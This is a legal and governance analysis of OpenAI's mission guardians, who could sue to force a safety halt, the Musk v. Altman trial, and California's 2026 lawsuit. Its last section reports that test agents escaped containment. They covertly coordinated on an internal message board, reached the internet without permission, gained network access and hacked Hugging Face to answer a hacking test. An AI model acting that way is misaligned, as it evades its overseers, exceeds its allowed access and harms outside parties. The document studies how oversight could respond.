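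The filing also covers what happens if the trust loses its share. KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*, a Reuters report, explains that if someone with no commitment to the mission obtained the share, the directors would still have to follow the public benefit provisions. But they could balance the interests differently, and the new holder could replace them.

### The argument that guardians may do too much

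Critics of these structures usually expect the guardians of a mission to do too little, because the company needs money, partners and staff. Fried and Reiter agree that this can happen, but they worry more that the guardians will do too much.

Fried and Reiter define guardians as people who choose their own successors and can override investors for the sake of a mission. Investors cannot dismiss guardians unless the company has a kill switch. Nobody can design a bonus that rewards guardians for success, because a goal like benefiting humanity is too open-ended to measure. Guardians may therefore make a decision that loses investors money and also sets back the mission, which Fried and Reiter call "double trouble". In their view, a loss to investors does not by itself make the arrangement a failure, because it exists to permit such losses when the mission requires them.

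Their main case began in 2000, when the consumer goods company Unilever bought Ben & Jerry's, a Vermont ice cream maker known for its progressive politics. To get the deal, Unilever agreed to a special board of eleven, two of whom it appointed. The nine independent directors elected one another, and only a majority of them could remove one of the nine. They had primary responsibility for Ben & Jerry's social mission and could stop uses of the trademark that they reasonably considered inconsistent with the brand's integrity. Unilever controlled finance and operations and appointed the chief executive.

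For about twenty years the two sides settled their disputes privately. In 2008 the chief executive proposed closing a factory in Waterbury, Vermont. The independent directors objected that this would betray the social mission, and by their account Unilever agreed to keep the factory open.

The relationship broke down over sales in Israeli settlements. Activists had pressed the board about these sales since about 2014, and Anuradha Mittal, who became chair in 2018, took a close interest in the issue. In July 2020 the board told management to plan an end to the sales. That October the company amended the license of its Israeli manufacturer, Avi Zinger, to cover only "the State of Israel". Zinger kept selling in the settlements anyway, apparently because Israeli law forbids businesses to refuse customers because of where they live.

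On July 19, 2021, Ben & Jerry's announced that it would not renew Zinger's license when it expired at the end of 2022. The chief executive had added a sentence to the announcement promising to stay in Israel "through a different arrangement". The board had not wanted it and disowned it in a separate statement to NBC the same day. Several American states then sold their Unilever securities, customers organized boycotts, and an activist investor intervened. Unilever's market value fell by more than Ben & Jerry's was worth.

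In 2022, before the old license ran out, Unilever gave Zinger everything needed to sell the ice cream in Israel and the settlements permanently. The directors' attempt to stop the sales had led to the permanent arrangement. They sued Unilever but failed to block the deal. Unilever spun off its ice cream business in 2025, and that December Ben & Jerry's removed Mittal as chair and set new term limits for directors.

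Fried and Reiter treat Altman's dismissal as the second case of double trouble. The directors put investors' money at risk, and several safety-minded researchers later left to start potential competitors. Fried and Reiter predict that few companies will again choose guardians whom investors cannot remove, and they advise regulators not to count on companies doing so.

### Why Hershey and Novo Nordisk are different

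Charitable bodies have controlled successful companies for decades without such crises. The Hershey Trust controls the American chocolate maker Hershey and uses its income to run a school for children from poor families. The Novo Nordisk Foundation in Denmark controls the drugmaker Novo Nordisk and funds medical research. Fried and Reiter set both aside because their missions fit investors' interests closely. When Hershey sells more chocolate, its investors earn more and the school has more to spend. Neither mission would often call for shutting down a profitable product.

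Fried and Reiter also exclude Bosch, Mozilla and Patagonia. Mission-driven organizations control these companies too, but the companies have no outside investors whose money a halt would put at risk.

The OpenAI Foundation partly resembles Hershey's trust, because its grants depend on the value of its shares. If its directors came to see grantmaking as their main work, they would have little reason to order a halt, and the Foundation, like Hershey's trust, would largely avoid conflict with investors. But it would no longer serve the purpose for which the attorneys general preserved its control.

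### How much the Ben & Jerry's case proves

Two failures are a small sample, and Fried and Reiter do not claim that guardians will always fail. They say they do not know whether OpenAI's arrangement is good for society. Fried discloses having been an expert witness in a confidential arbitration connected to one of the disputes in the paper.

Two differences weaken the comparison between the Ben & Jerry's case and an AI halt. Fried and Reiter themselves argue that the boycott fell outside the directors' mandate, which concerned matters such as sustainability and described the mission as "nonpartisan". A halt to prevent a dangerous release would clearly fall within the Foundation's purpose. The Ben & Jerry's directors also lost largely because Unilever chose the chief executive and controlled operations, so it could find another way to supply the ice cream. At OpenAI the Foundation appoints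 everyone on the company's board, and if that board refused to release a model, no owner would have the right to release it anyway.

The OpenAI case is also weak evidence because the dismissal did not concern product safety. It therefore does not show what happens when the people responsible for a safety mission enforce it and explain their reasons.

The guardians of an AI company could make the same kind of mistake as the Ben & Jerry's directors, who announced a decision without securing the means to carry it out. That risk is a good reason to plan a halt in advance, but a much weaker reason to let investors dismiss the people who might order one.

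### Guardians whom others can dismiss

The opposing view is that an override defeats the purpose of having guardians, because they matter most when a halt would be very expensive, and that is when those who hold the override have the most reason to use it. The threat of an override may be enough to prevent a halt, since trustees who expect to lose may never propose one. Fried and Reiter concede much of this, writing that Anthropic's kill switch limits the harm guardians can do to investors but also makes guardians more likely to do too little.

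A high voting threshold reduces the problem but doesn't remove it. A few impatient funds couldn't use an override that needed 85% of the votes, but investors could still use it to end a halt that had cost nearly all of them money. An override also has a benefit, because trustees who choose their own successors could become foolish or corrupt, and someone should be able to replace them. A court could do this for serious misconduct without giving the decision to people who profit from continued development.

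OpenAI's guardians are not fully secure either, because the attorneys general could agree to weaken the terms that protect them. A co-author of the paper told Fortune (2026) that it would not be surprising if OpenAI asked to change the October 2025 agreement after struggling to list its shares at a reasonable price.

| | OpenAI | Anthropic | Ben & Jerry's, 2000 to 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who appoints the guardians | The Foundation's directors choose their successors | Trustees choose their successors after consulting the company | Nine independent directors elected one another |
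| Whom they answer to | The attorneys general of Delaware and California | The company and large long-term stockholders, who can enforce the trust's terms | Nobody outside the board, apart from a director's ordinary legal duties |
| What they can stop | Releases directly, and probably training by replacing the company's directors | Nothing directly, but the directors they elect could stop releases or training | Harmful uses of the brand, but not Unilever's control of operations |
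| Who can remove them | Not investors | Founders and employees together can overrule the trust, on Mowshowitz's reading | On paper, only the other independent directors |

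## Who can force the board to act

Unlike Anthropic's trustees, the OpenAI Foundation's directors answer to the attorneys general of Delaware and California. A few private people may also be able to sue them. Anyone who sues needs standing, the legal right to bring a particular claim, and must win an order before the release or training run they object to is over.

### The attorneys general

Delaware's attorney general has the simplest route to court. The Foundation is a Delaware corporation, Delaware law defines its directors' duties, and the attorney general represents its beneficiaries, so nobody could seriously dispute standing. The attorney general would claim that the directors breached a duty, for example by continuing a training run they believed would harm the mission. This would be difficult to prove, because the business judgment rule would protect the directors unless the attorney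 general could show what they knew or believed, or that they had a personal stake.

The case would go to the Court of Chancery, where a judge decides without a jury. The judge could forbid an action, reverse a transaction or make disloyal directors repay the charity. Removing a director is harder, because Delaware's corporation statute requires a judgment that the director was disloyal and then a further case showing bad faith and a need to prevent irreparable harm. Only the corporation, or someone suing on its behalf, can use that procedure, so an attorney general might have to rely on the court's general power over charities. The attorney general can also ask the court to revoke the charter of a corporation that abuses its powers. Revocation is useful mainly as a threat, because it would destroy the body that is supposed to control the company.

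California's attorney general supervises charities under a statute that covers their assets and their compliance with their founding documents. The office can demand papers and testimony before suing, and it has ten years to sue over a breach of charitable trust, far longer than most private plaintiffs get. But a California court would normally apply Delaware law to the directors' duties, so the attorney general could not avoid the business judgment rule by suing there.

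Both attorneys general are elected, and a halt could be unpopular. In the 2025 memorandum, the California Attorney General recorded that OpenAI brings the state thousands of jobs and over a billion dollars a year in economic benefit. In the same document, OpenAI promised to keep the Foundation's and the company's headquarters in California. An attorney general who asked a judge to stop OpenAI's work would put some of those jobs at risk.

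Nobody can compel an attorney general to sue. In California, a private person can ask the attorney general for permission to sue in the state's name as a "relator", but the attorney general can refuse.

### Enforcing the restructuring agreements

A breach of an agreement is easier to prove than a breach of fiduciary duty, because the directors' beliefs don't matter. If the Foundation took away the SSC's power to halt a release, California's attorney general would need to show only that the Foundation had agreed to preserve that power and did not. Both sides agreed in advance that disputes under the memorandum would go to the San Francisco Superior Court.

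The Foundation and the attorney general are the only parties to the memorandum, although many of its promises concern what the company will do. Because the company is not a party, the attorney general would probably ask the judge to make the Foundation use its control over the company. Members of the public are not parties either and almost certainly could not enforce the agreement.

The OpenAI Foundation has to give the attorney general 21 days' written notice before it consents to a change of control of the company, a change to the company's mission, a serious weakening of the Class N shares, or a move of either headquarters out of California. A notice that leaves out required information does not count as filed, so the 21 days do not begin. The attorney general can hire experts to review the plan and charge the Foundation for reasonable costs. Three weeks is enough time to ask a judge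 for an injunction, but the notice clause does not give the attorney general a veto.

None of this helps much with a sudden safety dispute. The Foundation does not have to give notice before the company starts a dangerous training run or ends a halt. The attorney general might hear of the problem at a routine meeting, since senior company staff must be available every quarter and members of the Foundation's Mission and Strategy Committee twice a year. Even if a direct question there produced no immediate action, directors who had answered it could not easily claim later that they had never considered the risk.

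In return for OpenAI's commitments, California's attorney general agreed not to object to the restructuring but reserved all other rights. The attorney general also agreed that the memorandum would not decide either side's rights in any other litigation. OpenAI therefore cannot use it as a general defense to a later lawsuit.

The promise not to object also applied only if OpenAI had told the truth and left out no important facts, and if nothing had changed enough to make its information out of date. If OpenAI made a false statement during the review, the attorney general could argue that this condition had failed and challenge the restructuring. The condition covers more than the written promises. An oral assurance left out of the final text is not a term of the agreement, but it may be part of the information the attorney general relied on.

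The memorandum does not specify a remedy for a false statement. A judge could in theory reverse the restructuring, but would be very reluctant to cancel shares in the new company that investors have since bought for billions of dollars. The Foundation would more likely receive extra shares or stronger powers. The attorney general would also have to show that the statement was false in 2025. If OpenAI sincerely made a promise about safety that October and broke it the following summer, that would be a breach, not a misrepresentation.

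Delaware's attorney general would most naturally enforce that state's terms in the Court of Chancery.

### A dissenting director or a person with a special interest

A Foundation director who is outvoted on a halt and believes the majority breached its duty has a strong right to information under Delaware law, but only a doubtful right to sue. Directors may inspect the corporation's records for any purpose reasonably related to their position, and the Court of Chancery can enforce this right quickly. However, in *Schoon v. Smith* (2008), the Delaware Supreme Court held that being a director of an ordinary corporation does not by itself entitle a person to sue on its behalf.

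Members of a Delaware nonprofit can generally sue on its behalf, much as stockholders can for a business. Under OpenAI's 2016 bylaws, the directors were the members. If the current bylaws keep that rule, a dissenting director could probably sue as a member.

California's courts are more willing to let a charity's trustees sue. In *Holt v. College of Osteopathic Physicians and Surgeons* (1964), a minority of a college's trustees sued to stop the majority from abandoning osteopathy for conventional medicine, and the California Supreme Court let them proceed. *Order Denying OpenAI Defendants' Motion for Summary Judgment* (FindLaw), a January 2026 ruling in Elon Musk's lawsuit, explains the reasoning. The *Holt* court wanted to protect charities from harassment by the general public, but it did not think this concern justified barring suits by a charity's managers, who are few and responsible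 for its affairs. It also saw practical problems in leaving all enforcement to the attorney general.

A director who heard the rest of the board discuss a halt may achieve more by going to an attorney general than by suing, because the director can testify about what the others believed. If the majority agreed in private that a halt would serve the mission better and then voted to continue, that testimony could make an otherwise hopeless case strong.

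Under *Holt*, other people with a "sufficient special interest" in a charity can also sue. They have to stand out from the public, which is nearly impossible for the Foundation's beneficiaries because they are all of humanity. Courts can be strict even with small groups. In 2006, Pennsylvania's Supreme Court refused to let the alumni association of the Hershey Trust's school challenge the loosening of reforms at the trust. A business that OpenAI's agents had hacked would stand out from the public, but its claim for its own losses would not give it a right to enforce the charity's purpose.

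### Musk v. Altman

Donors have the best-tested claim of any private group, because Musk took his to trial. He gave OpenAI about $38 million between 2016 and 2020, including $12.7 million for office rent. In August 2024 he sued OpenAI, Altman and Brockman in federal court in California.

Musk's main theory was that his gifts had created a charitable trust. California recognizes such a trust if a donor shows an intention to create it, hands over property, and has a charitable purpose. Musk argued that he gave the money for a nonprofit that would develop AI openly and for the public, and that the defendants broke those terms by turning OpenAI into a closed, for-profit business. In 2019, OpenAI moved all its employees and "substantially all" of its intellectual property out of the nonprofit.

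This theory protects the terms of a particular gift, whereas fiduciary duty protects the charity's purpose as a whole. A donor can therefore use the theory to avoid the business judgment rule. If a board accepted money on the condition that the money fund open research, it cannot defend itself by showing that it made an informed decision to do something else.

Musk asked for a preliminary injunction, an order that applies until trial, to stop OpenAI from converting to a for-profit or transferring important assets, among other things. Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers refused in March 2025. She called the request "extraordinary" in her *Order Denying Motion for a Preliminary Injunction* (US District Court for the Northern District of California, 2025) because it sought the final result of the case on a cursory record. Law360's *Musk Fails To Block OpenAI From Turning Into For-Profit Entity* quotes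 her view that whether a trust existed "remains a toss-up".

Although OpenAI won this ruling, the judge thought that if there was a trust and OpenAI was breaching it, fairness would favor an injunction, because Altman and Brockman had promised not to use OpenAI to enrich themselves. She also offered an early trial on this claim because of the public interest at stake. The whole case would probably not have been ready for trial until 2027 or 2028.

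Musk asked California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, to join the lawsuit as a plaintiff, and named him as a defendant when he did not respond. According to MLex's *California AG Bonta asks to be dismissed from Musk-OpenAI US lawsuit* (2025), Bonta asked to leave the case, citing the Eleventh Amendment, which limits lawsuits against states in federal court. He negotiated with OpenAI separately.

In January 2026 OpenAI tried to end the case before trial by arguing that Musk lacked standing. It said that a donor has no right to enforce a charitable trust, and that Musk had lost any such right by giving much of the money through donor-advised funds, whose sponsors legally own what donors put into them. Gonzalez Rogers let the case proceed, relying on *Holt* and on a 2005 decision in which a California court let a foundation sue over a professorship it had paid for at the University of California,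 Los Angeles. She also cited the *Restatement (Third) of Trusts*, an influential summary of American law that lists donors who create a charitable trust among those who can enforce it.

The same ruling set out damaging evidence from November 2017, when Brockman wrote privately that he did not want to say that he and his colleagues were committed to the nonprofit, because if they changed its form three months later, "then it was a lie".

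Fortune (2026) reported that Musk dropped his fraud claims just before trial, leaving only two of the 26 claims in his November 2024 complaint. He still claimed breach of charitable trust and unjust enrichment, meaning that the defendants had unfairly profited at his expense. The judge split the trial into a phase on liability and a possible later phase on remedies, and made the jury advisory, according to Daily Journal's *Musk's case against OpenAI to proceed in bifurcated trial*. An advisory jury gives its opinion, but the judge decides.

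The Washington Examiner's *Musk vows to appeal after losing case against OpenAI* reports that Musk sought hundreds of billions of dollars in damages, Altman's removal from the board and an end to OpenAI's for-profit status. He wanted the money to go to OpenAI's charity. He did not ask for a halt to any release or training run.

After a three-week trial in Oakland and two hours of deliberation, the nine jurors found on May 18, 2026, that Musk had sued too late. OPB's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026) reports that Gonzalez Rogers adopted their verdict and dismissed the claims the same day. Microsoft, which Musk had accused of helping with the breach, won on the same ground.

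The charitable trust claim had a three-year time limit, so what Musk knew before August 2021 was critical. According to the January ruling, Altman sent him draft terms for the capped-profit company in August 2018 and a draft of the public announcement in March 2019. In September 2020, Musk wrote publicly that OpenAI was "essentially captured by Microsoft". His lawyers offered a different timeline, which did not persuade the jury, although according to the Daily Journal it had been enough for the judge to refuse OpenAI's earlier requests to dismiss the case as late.

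The verdict form shows answers only to the questions about timing (The Decoder, 2026), so it does not support the claim OpenAI's lawyer William Savitt made after the verdict, that the jurors had found Musk's accounts to be "stories, not facts". No court has decided whether Musk's gifts created a trust, whether Altman or Brockman breached it, or whether charity law allowed OpenAI to move its work into a for-profit business. The case never raised the question of whether a board can have a duty to halt, and during the trial the judge put existential risk from AI outside its scope.

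Musk announced that he would appeal to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states. By late May, his lawyers were preparing the appeal and a possible second phase on his antitrust claims, according to *Following OpenAI win over Musk, doubts remain about antitrust claims* (Swift, 2026). The Ninth Circuit does not appear to have ruled by early December. A losing party usually cannot appeal until the trial court has resolved every claim, unless the judge allows an earlier appeal, so the antitrust claims could delay a decision. Musk's chances seem poor. The judge suggested as much, and law professor Shubha Ghosh says in Syracuse University College of Law's *He Took Too Long* that appeals on this kind of point very rarely succeed.

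The ruling on standing could help another donor, but other judges do not have to follow it. A donor who sued promptly over a new training run would avoid Musk's timing problem. They would still have to show that the run violated a condition of their gift, which would be hard if they had given money to support OpenAI's work in general. The Foundation's wealth now comes almost entirely from its shares, so few recent donors are likely to have attached such conditions.

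### Stockholders and section 367

Stockholders can sue the company's directors, but not the Foundation's directors in that role. Under Section 367 of Delaware's corporation law, stockholders who accuse a PBC's board of breaching its duty to balance must own, alone or together, at least 2% of the outstanding shares. If the shares trade on a national exchange, the minimum is 2% or shares worth $2 million, whichever is less.

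At a valuation of $1.25 trillion, 2% of the company is worth about $25 billion. Only the Foundation, Microsoft and a few other very large investors could meet that threshold alone. After a listing, any moderately large fund could meet the $2 million threshold, and so could a wealthy critic of OpenAI who bought shares in order to sue. But someone suing on the corporation's behalf generally must have owned stock when the alleged wrong happened, so a critic would have to buy shares before a dangerous release to sue over it.

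Section 367's minimum holding requirement may not apply to the most useful claim, which is that the directors violated the certificate's mission-only clause by considering lost sales in a safety decision. A stockholder who brought this claim would be enforcing that clause rather than the duty to balance. The company would argue that it is really a balancing claim, and no court has settled the question.

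Most investors would rather sue to end a halt than to force one. The Foundation is an exception, but it has little need to sue because it can replace the directors.

### The federal tax authority

The Internal Revenue Service (IRS) can punish a charity that serves private interests. Federal law bans "private inurement", which means passing a charity's earnings to insiders. It lets charities benefit other private people only incidentally. For example, a nonprofit hospital can pay its surgeons a fair salary, but it cannot exist mainly to make them rich.

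If an insider receives more from a charity than they give in return, the IRS can tax the insider on the excess. Suppose the Foundation paid a firm owned by one of its directors $30 million for services worth $20 million. The initial tax on the $10 million excess would be 25%, or $2.5 million. If nobody corrected the deal in time, a further tax of 200%, or $20 million, would follow. Directors who knowingly approved the payment could owe smaller penalties.

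The rules on subsidiaries depend on their legal form. A charity that joins a partnership is treated for tax purposes as carrying on the partnership's activities itself, so it normally has to keep enough control to ensure the work serves its charitable purpose. In a 1998 ruling on hospitals, the IRS approved a venture in which the charity chose three of five board members and the governing documents put charity ahead of profit. It rejected a similar venture in which the charity and its for-profit partner chose three members each.

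Tax law would normally have treated OpenAI's old capped-profit business as a partnership throughout, so the Foundation had a tax reason to keep control. The arrangement also worried OpenAI's leaders. In February 2022, OpenAI's plans included removing the nonprofit from formal control "to mitigate private benefit risk", according to the January ruling in Musk's case.

The present company is a corporation, and tax law generally treats a corporation's activities as its own. The Foundation's tax exemption therefore depends much less on how it uses its control, and the 2025 restructuring removed one source of pressure on its board. Too much control can now be a problem, because the IRS may treat a subsidiary's business as the charity's if the charity runs the subsidiary's daily affairs so closely that the two are not really separate. An occasional safety order is very different from daily management,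 though a company lawyer might still cite this risk to discourage a halt.

If the IRS classed the Foundation as a private foundation instead of a public charity, the Foundation and its insiders together generally could not hold more than 20% of a business's voting stock. OpenAI's nonprofit has filed the kind of return that public charities use. Keeping public charity status usually requires broad public support, which could become difficult for an organization that depends on its shares in one company for funding.

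The IRS is a poor enforcer of a duty to halt. It cannot order a halt, and revoking the Foundation's tax exemption would cost the charity money without changing its purpose under state law. Outsiders can send the IRS a complaint, but federal courts rarely let them sue over someone else's tax status.

| Who might act | Claim | Main obstacle | Most realistic result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attorneys general | Breach of duty or of the restructuring agreements | Proving what directors believed, and political will | Documents, a new decision or stronger oversight |
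| Dissenting director | Breach of duty by the majority | Doubtful standing in Delaware | Access to records, or evidence for an attorney general |
| Donor | Breach of the terms of a gift | Showing a specific condition, and suing in time | Enforcement of that condition |
| Person with a special interest | Breach of charitable trust | Standing out from the rest of humanity | Dismissal |
| Company stockholders | Failure to balance, or breach of the mission-only clause | The 2% threshold before a listing, and little desire for a halt | A new decision by the company's board |
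| IRS | Private benefit or inurement | No power over safety decisions | Taxes or loss of exemption |

### California's suit of November 2026

On November 16, 2026, Bonta sued the Foundation and the company in San Francisco Superior Court. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* accuses them of testing dangerous models without adequate safeguards and misleading the public about it. It centers on the July attack on Hugging Face. According to allegations reported in Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026), OpenAI had told investigators about more than 80 occasions when it lost control of agents during testing but had publicly disclosed only 27.

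The lawsuit came less than seven weeks after Bonta's office served a subpoena on OpenAI. According to the complaint, the company responded to the state's subpoenas with little more than public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages. OpenAI's spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, replied that the suit seemed to single out the company for a problem that every major AI laboratory has found (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). Pusateri added that OpenAI had published detailed reports and strengthened its safeguards. The court has not yet ruled on the allegations.

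The caption cites the Unfair Competition Law, which prohibits unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices, and the law of public nuisance, which allows the state to stop conduct that interferes with rights the whole community shares. Neither law concerns charities. Bonta could have accused the Foundation's directors of neglecting their mission, but he instead sued OpenAI much as the state might sue an ordinary business.

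This choice helps the state because a judge in a nuisance case looks at the danger and at what the defendant did about it. Bonta doesn't have to prove that any director acted in bad faith, and the business judgment rule is no defense. The state also avoids the unsettled question of whether a charity's purpose can require a halt, so a win would leave that question open, and a loss would not show that the Foundation's directors had done their duty.

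The state could still bring a case under charity law after suing under these laws first. Bonta reserved that right in 2025, and documents from this lawsuit could supply the evidence. If they showed that the SSC had received clear warnings and knowingly ignored them, the state would have the beginnings of an oversight claim.

The Foundation can argue, as the company cannot, that a parent corporation is not normally liable for a subsidiary's conduct just because it controls the subsidiary. The company runs the tests. The complaint's introduction refers to the two defendants together as "OpenAI", but to win against the Foundation, the state will probably have to show what the Foundation itself did, said or allowed.

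Bonta wants the court to order OpenAI to stop the unlawful practices and end the nuisance. According to Xinhua, he also seeks the return of improperly obtained money, the surrender of profits, and a civil penalty of $2,500 from each defendant for each violation. If each of 80 incidents counted as one violation, the two defendants would together owe $400,000. OpenAI has recently been losing that much about every four minutes. If the judge instead counted each misled user as a violation, a million such users would mean a penalty of $2.5 billion for each defendant. The Foundation would pay any penalty out of charitable assets, whereas the goal of a charity-law case is normally to return money to the charity.

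The order to end the nuisance could matter much more than the money. California judges have used such orders creatively. In 2017, for example, an appeals court upheld an order making paint manufacturers pay to deal with lead paint in older homes. A judge who agreed with Bonta could forbid OpenAI from testing models with advanced hacking skills until an independent expert had approved the test environment. In effect, that would halt some training and internal use. The allegations give much less support for stopping a release, because they concern experimental models with their safeguards removed. They give almost no support for a wind-down.

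OpenAI will probably argue that it has already fixed the problem and that nuisance law was never meant to cover software testing. The state can best answer the first argument by pointing to the number of incidents.

Other states have also acted, though not as charity supervisors. The Pennsylvania Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI* describes a group of 15 states seeking information about the July breach. At least eight states had already sued OpenAI over harm from its chatbot. Delaware's attorney general is not publicly known to have filed a comparable suit.

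### Would a court order a halt?

A court would be much more likely to order disclosure, a new decision or new directors than an open-ended halt, because judges prefer orders they can supervise. A judge can easily check whether the Foundation has handed over a safety report or whether five disinterested directors have met and voted. An order to stop "dangerous training" would require the judge to decide which runs are dangerous, and to decide again whenever the company changed its plans.

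The remedy should also fit the breach. If the directors decided carelessly or had a conflict of interest, the judge would probably order a new decision, if necessary by directors whom the Foundation appoints for that purpose. The directors making the new decision might lawfully choose not to halt.

A lasting court-ordered halt is plausible only if the activity clearly violates a statute, or if the directors continued it while believing that only a halt would protect the mission. Even then, the judge would probably let the board propose a safer alternative first.

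A lawsuit can take too long to stop a training run. Musk waited more than 21 months from filing his federal suit to the verdict, even though the judge had expedited his main claim. A four-month training run would be over long before such a trial. A plaintiff would therefore need a preliminary injunction, or a temporary restraining order lasting days or weeks.

Federal courts grant a preliminary injunction only if the plaintiff will probably win, would otherwise suffer irreparable harm, and can show that fairness and the public interest favor the order. State courts use similar tests. An attorney general with evidence that a model had escaped its test environment the week before could make a strong case on harm. OpenAI would answer that a delay would cost billions of dollars and help its competitors. If engineers could save the unfinished model and resume later, the judge might think a proper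 hearing was worth a two-week pause.

California's attorney general has another advantage in seeking an injunction. When a statute specifically allows one and the state shows that it will probably win, California courts presume that the harm to the public outweighs the harm to the defendant. Public officials also usually don't have to post the bond that private plaintiffs must post to cover the defendant's losses if the order turns out to be wrong. Few donors or directors could post a bond large enough to cover the cost of delaying a major model.

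Interim orders can also hinder a halt. Suppose the Foundation replaces the company's directors to stop a training run, and the old directors claim that the replacement was invalid. While the Court of Chancery decides who is in office, it often limits the company to its ordinary business. The old directors would argue that training is ordinary business, and the run might continue under the court's order. The Foundation could reduce this risk by following its own procedures exactly and asking the judge at the outset to make an exception for a run with a serious safety warning.

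## The test applied to OpenAI's agent incidents of 2026

Between May and September 2026, OpenAI repeatedly lost control of AI agents, models that use software tools to carry out tasks on their own. It twice paused some of its training and then restarted it. No court has decided whether the Foundation's directors met their legal duties during those months. But enough information is public to apply the legal test to the return to testing in early July, the partial pause announced in mid-August, and the restart of OpenAI's largest training run on August 28.

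### Eight weeks of missed warnings

The incidents began during training runs for research models that OpenAI never meant to release. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), an agent left a note for other agents on an internal system on May 12. OpenAI had meant to keep these agents apart, but they began using the system as a message board. By late May, some had also reached the internet without permission, and an internal team had noticed both problems.

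On June 27 a security tool raised an alert, which staff traced to agents using the message board to move through OpenAI's network. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the staff on call decided not to stop the test. A week later the agents' activity crashed the system. The security team fixed the weaknesses it knew about and rebuilt the system, which happened to erase the message board. Testing resumed on July 7, according to Not For Private Gain, and by the next day the agents had internet access and a new message board. OpenAI says the leaders who handled the crash had not known about the old message board, although other employees had seen it in May and June.

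Starting on July 11, hundreds of agents attacked Hugging Face for about two and a half days, looking for answers to a very difficult hacking test. Agents also gained administrator access to part of OpenAI's research network. Hugging Face announced the break-in on July 16. OpenAI says its alarm went off on July 19, and that it linked the two events the next day and disclosed its role on July 21. According to the California Attorney General, OpenAI has also claimed that it learned of its loss of control only after Hugging Face told it about the attack.

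### Two pauses and a release

After the attack, OpenAI stopped its most advanced models from running in research systems where they could execute code or use the internet, then restored the work piece by piece. For two weeks, it also paused reinforcement learning, a kind of training in which a model earns rewards for completing tasks, on the latest models it planned to release. OpenAI announced this pause on August 18, but *OpenAI pauses training a second time* (Kahn, 2026) dates its start to late July. The largest planned training run stayed on hold longer, while smaller runs and tests continued. *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (Forlini, 2026) describes this as the first time OpenAI had paused any development over safety.

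On August 7, OpenAI concluded that Astra, an unreleased model that had played no part in the attack, might have reached the Critical level of hacking ability. OpenAI wrote that it "cannot rule out" this in a statement reproduced by the Office of Rep. Lieu, a member of Congress. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) quotes a White House official as confirming that OpenAI had told the government it would delay the release.

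OpenAI published its technical report on the attack on August 26, the same day that two outside groups, METR and Redwood Research, published a separate report. On August 28, OpenAI restarted the large training run for future versions of Astra. On September 1, it confirmed that Astra was Critical and judged its safeguards good enough for release. Astra was the first model at that level that OpenAI had planned to release, according to Fortune (2026). Siddiqui (2026) reported in *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* that by September 11 customers were using Astra so heavily that OpenAI had stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200 plan.

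On September 20 another agent reached the internet during a test, despite the new safeguards. OpenAI disclosed this five days later and again paused training of its most advanced models. It promised to resume "only when we are confident that we have additional safeguards" in place (Condon, 2026, *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*), and it expected to have to pause again. Reuters' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that OpenAI announced the restart on October 23, after tightening security and barring internet access. The second pause lasted about four weeks.

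More incidents from the spring and summer came to light throughout the autumn. *Media Monitor* (2026), a summary of an MIT Technology Review article, reports that Australia's government learned of a breach of its national health-care system 84 days after it happened. Mark Chen, OpenAI's chief research officer, told the magazine that the known escapes belonged to one cluster in May and June, which OpenAI blamed on testing procedures it had since dropped. The September escape came after that cluster. According to California's lawsuit, OpenAI has admitted over 80 losses of control during testing, but it has not said how many its directors knew about, or when they learned of them.

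### What the Preparedness Framework required

The Preparedness Framework has two tests for a Critical level of hacking ability. A model meets the first if it can find unknown flaws in many well-protected critical systems and build working attacks on them without human help. It meets the second if, given only a general goal, it can devise and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-protected target. If a model meets either test, OpenAI has promised to halt development until it has specified adequate safeguards.

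The framework did not list any such safeguards. OpenAI had intended to add them before any model became Critical. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) notes that most of the framework's text dates to 2023. On August 18, eleven days after the preliminary finding about Astra, OpenAI promised to revise the framework, but Not For Private Gain found in September that OpenAI had not updated it since April 2025.

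OpenAI can argue that it followed the framework in substance. It delayed Astra, described stricter security and monitoring in its August announcement, and restarted the large run only after putting them in place. Not For Private Gain replies that OpenAI was improvising rules it should have written in advance.

OpenAI also never completely stopped developing Astra, because training and tests that met the new security rules could continue after August 7. The company could answer that the duty to stop began only when it formally classed Astra as Critical, which it did on September 1, four days after restarting the large run. On that reading, OpenAI can avoid a halt by finishing its safeguards before its assessment, which may be sensible engineering but makes the promise to stop much weaker than it sounds.

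The framework is company policy, so breaking it would not by itself breach the directors' duties. It is still useful evidence, because OpenAI wrote it before having a Critical model to sell. A director who knew that management was departing from the framework should at least have asked why.

### Who decided to pause

OpenAI has not revealed who ordered the first pause, and its announcements use "we". Jakub Pachocki, the chief scientist, explained the decision to reporters, and in September the researcher Micah Carroll announced that OpenAI had stopped running its most capable models. Management therefore probably made both decisions, although the SSC or the company's board may have requested or approved them. Who had the authority to make them may not have been entirely clear inside the company either, since OpenAI promised in its August 26 account to set clearer rules on "who can stop a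 run or approve restarting it".

The public evidence about the SSC comes mainly from OpenAI (2026), the company's July 21 notice about the attack and its later updates. OpenAI was regularly briefing the committee on its new security controls. It described its review of the attack as having "oversight from the Safety and Security Committee" and planned to discuss the results with the committee under the Preparedness Framework once the review was complete.

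There is no public evidence that anyone told the SSC about the message board, the June alert or the July crash before the attack, and it is not known whether the committee approved either restart. The committee probably reviewed Astra before the release, since Kolter referred to a "final review" of models when he testified in the Musk case. OpenAI has not described a similar routine for training runs.

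### The five questions at three dates

The table gives the most likely answers on the public facts. Minutes or emails could change several of them.

| | Early July | Mid-August | August 28 |
|---|---|---|---|
| What did the Foundation's board know? | Probably nothing about the escapes | The attack, the new controls and the warning about Astra | Also the published findings about the attack |
| What could it have stopped? | Testing, though the SSC's power over internal use is uncertain | Astra's release, and less certainly training | Astra's release, and less certainly the restart |
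| Was stopping permitted? | Yes | Yes | Yes |
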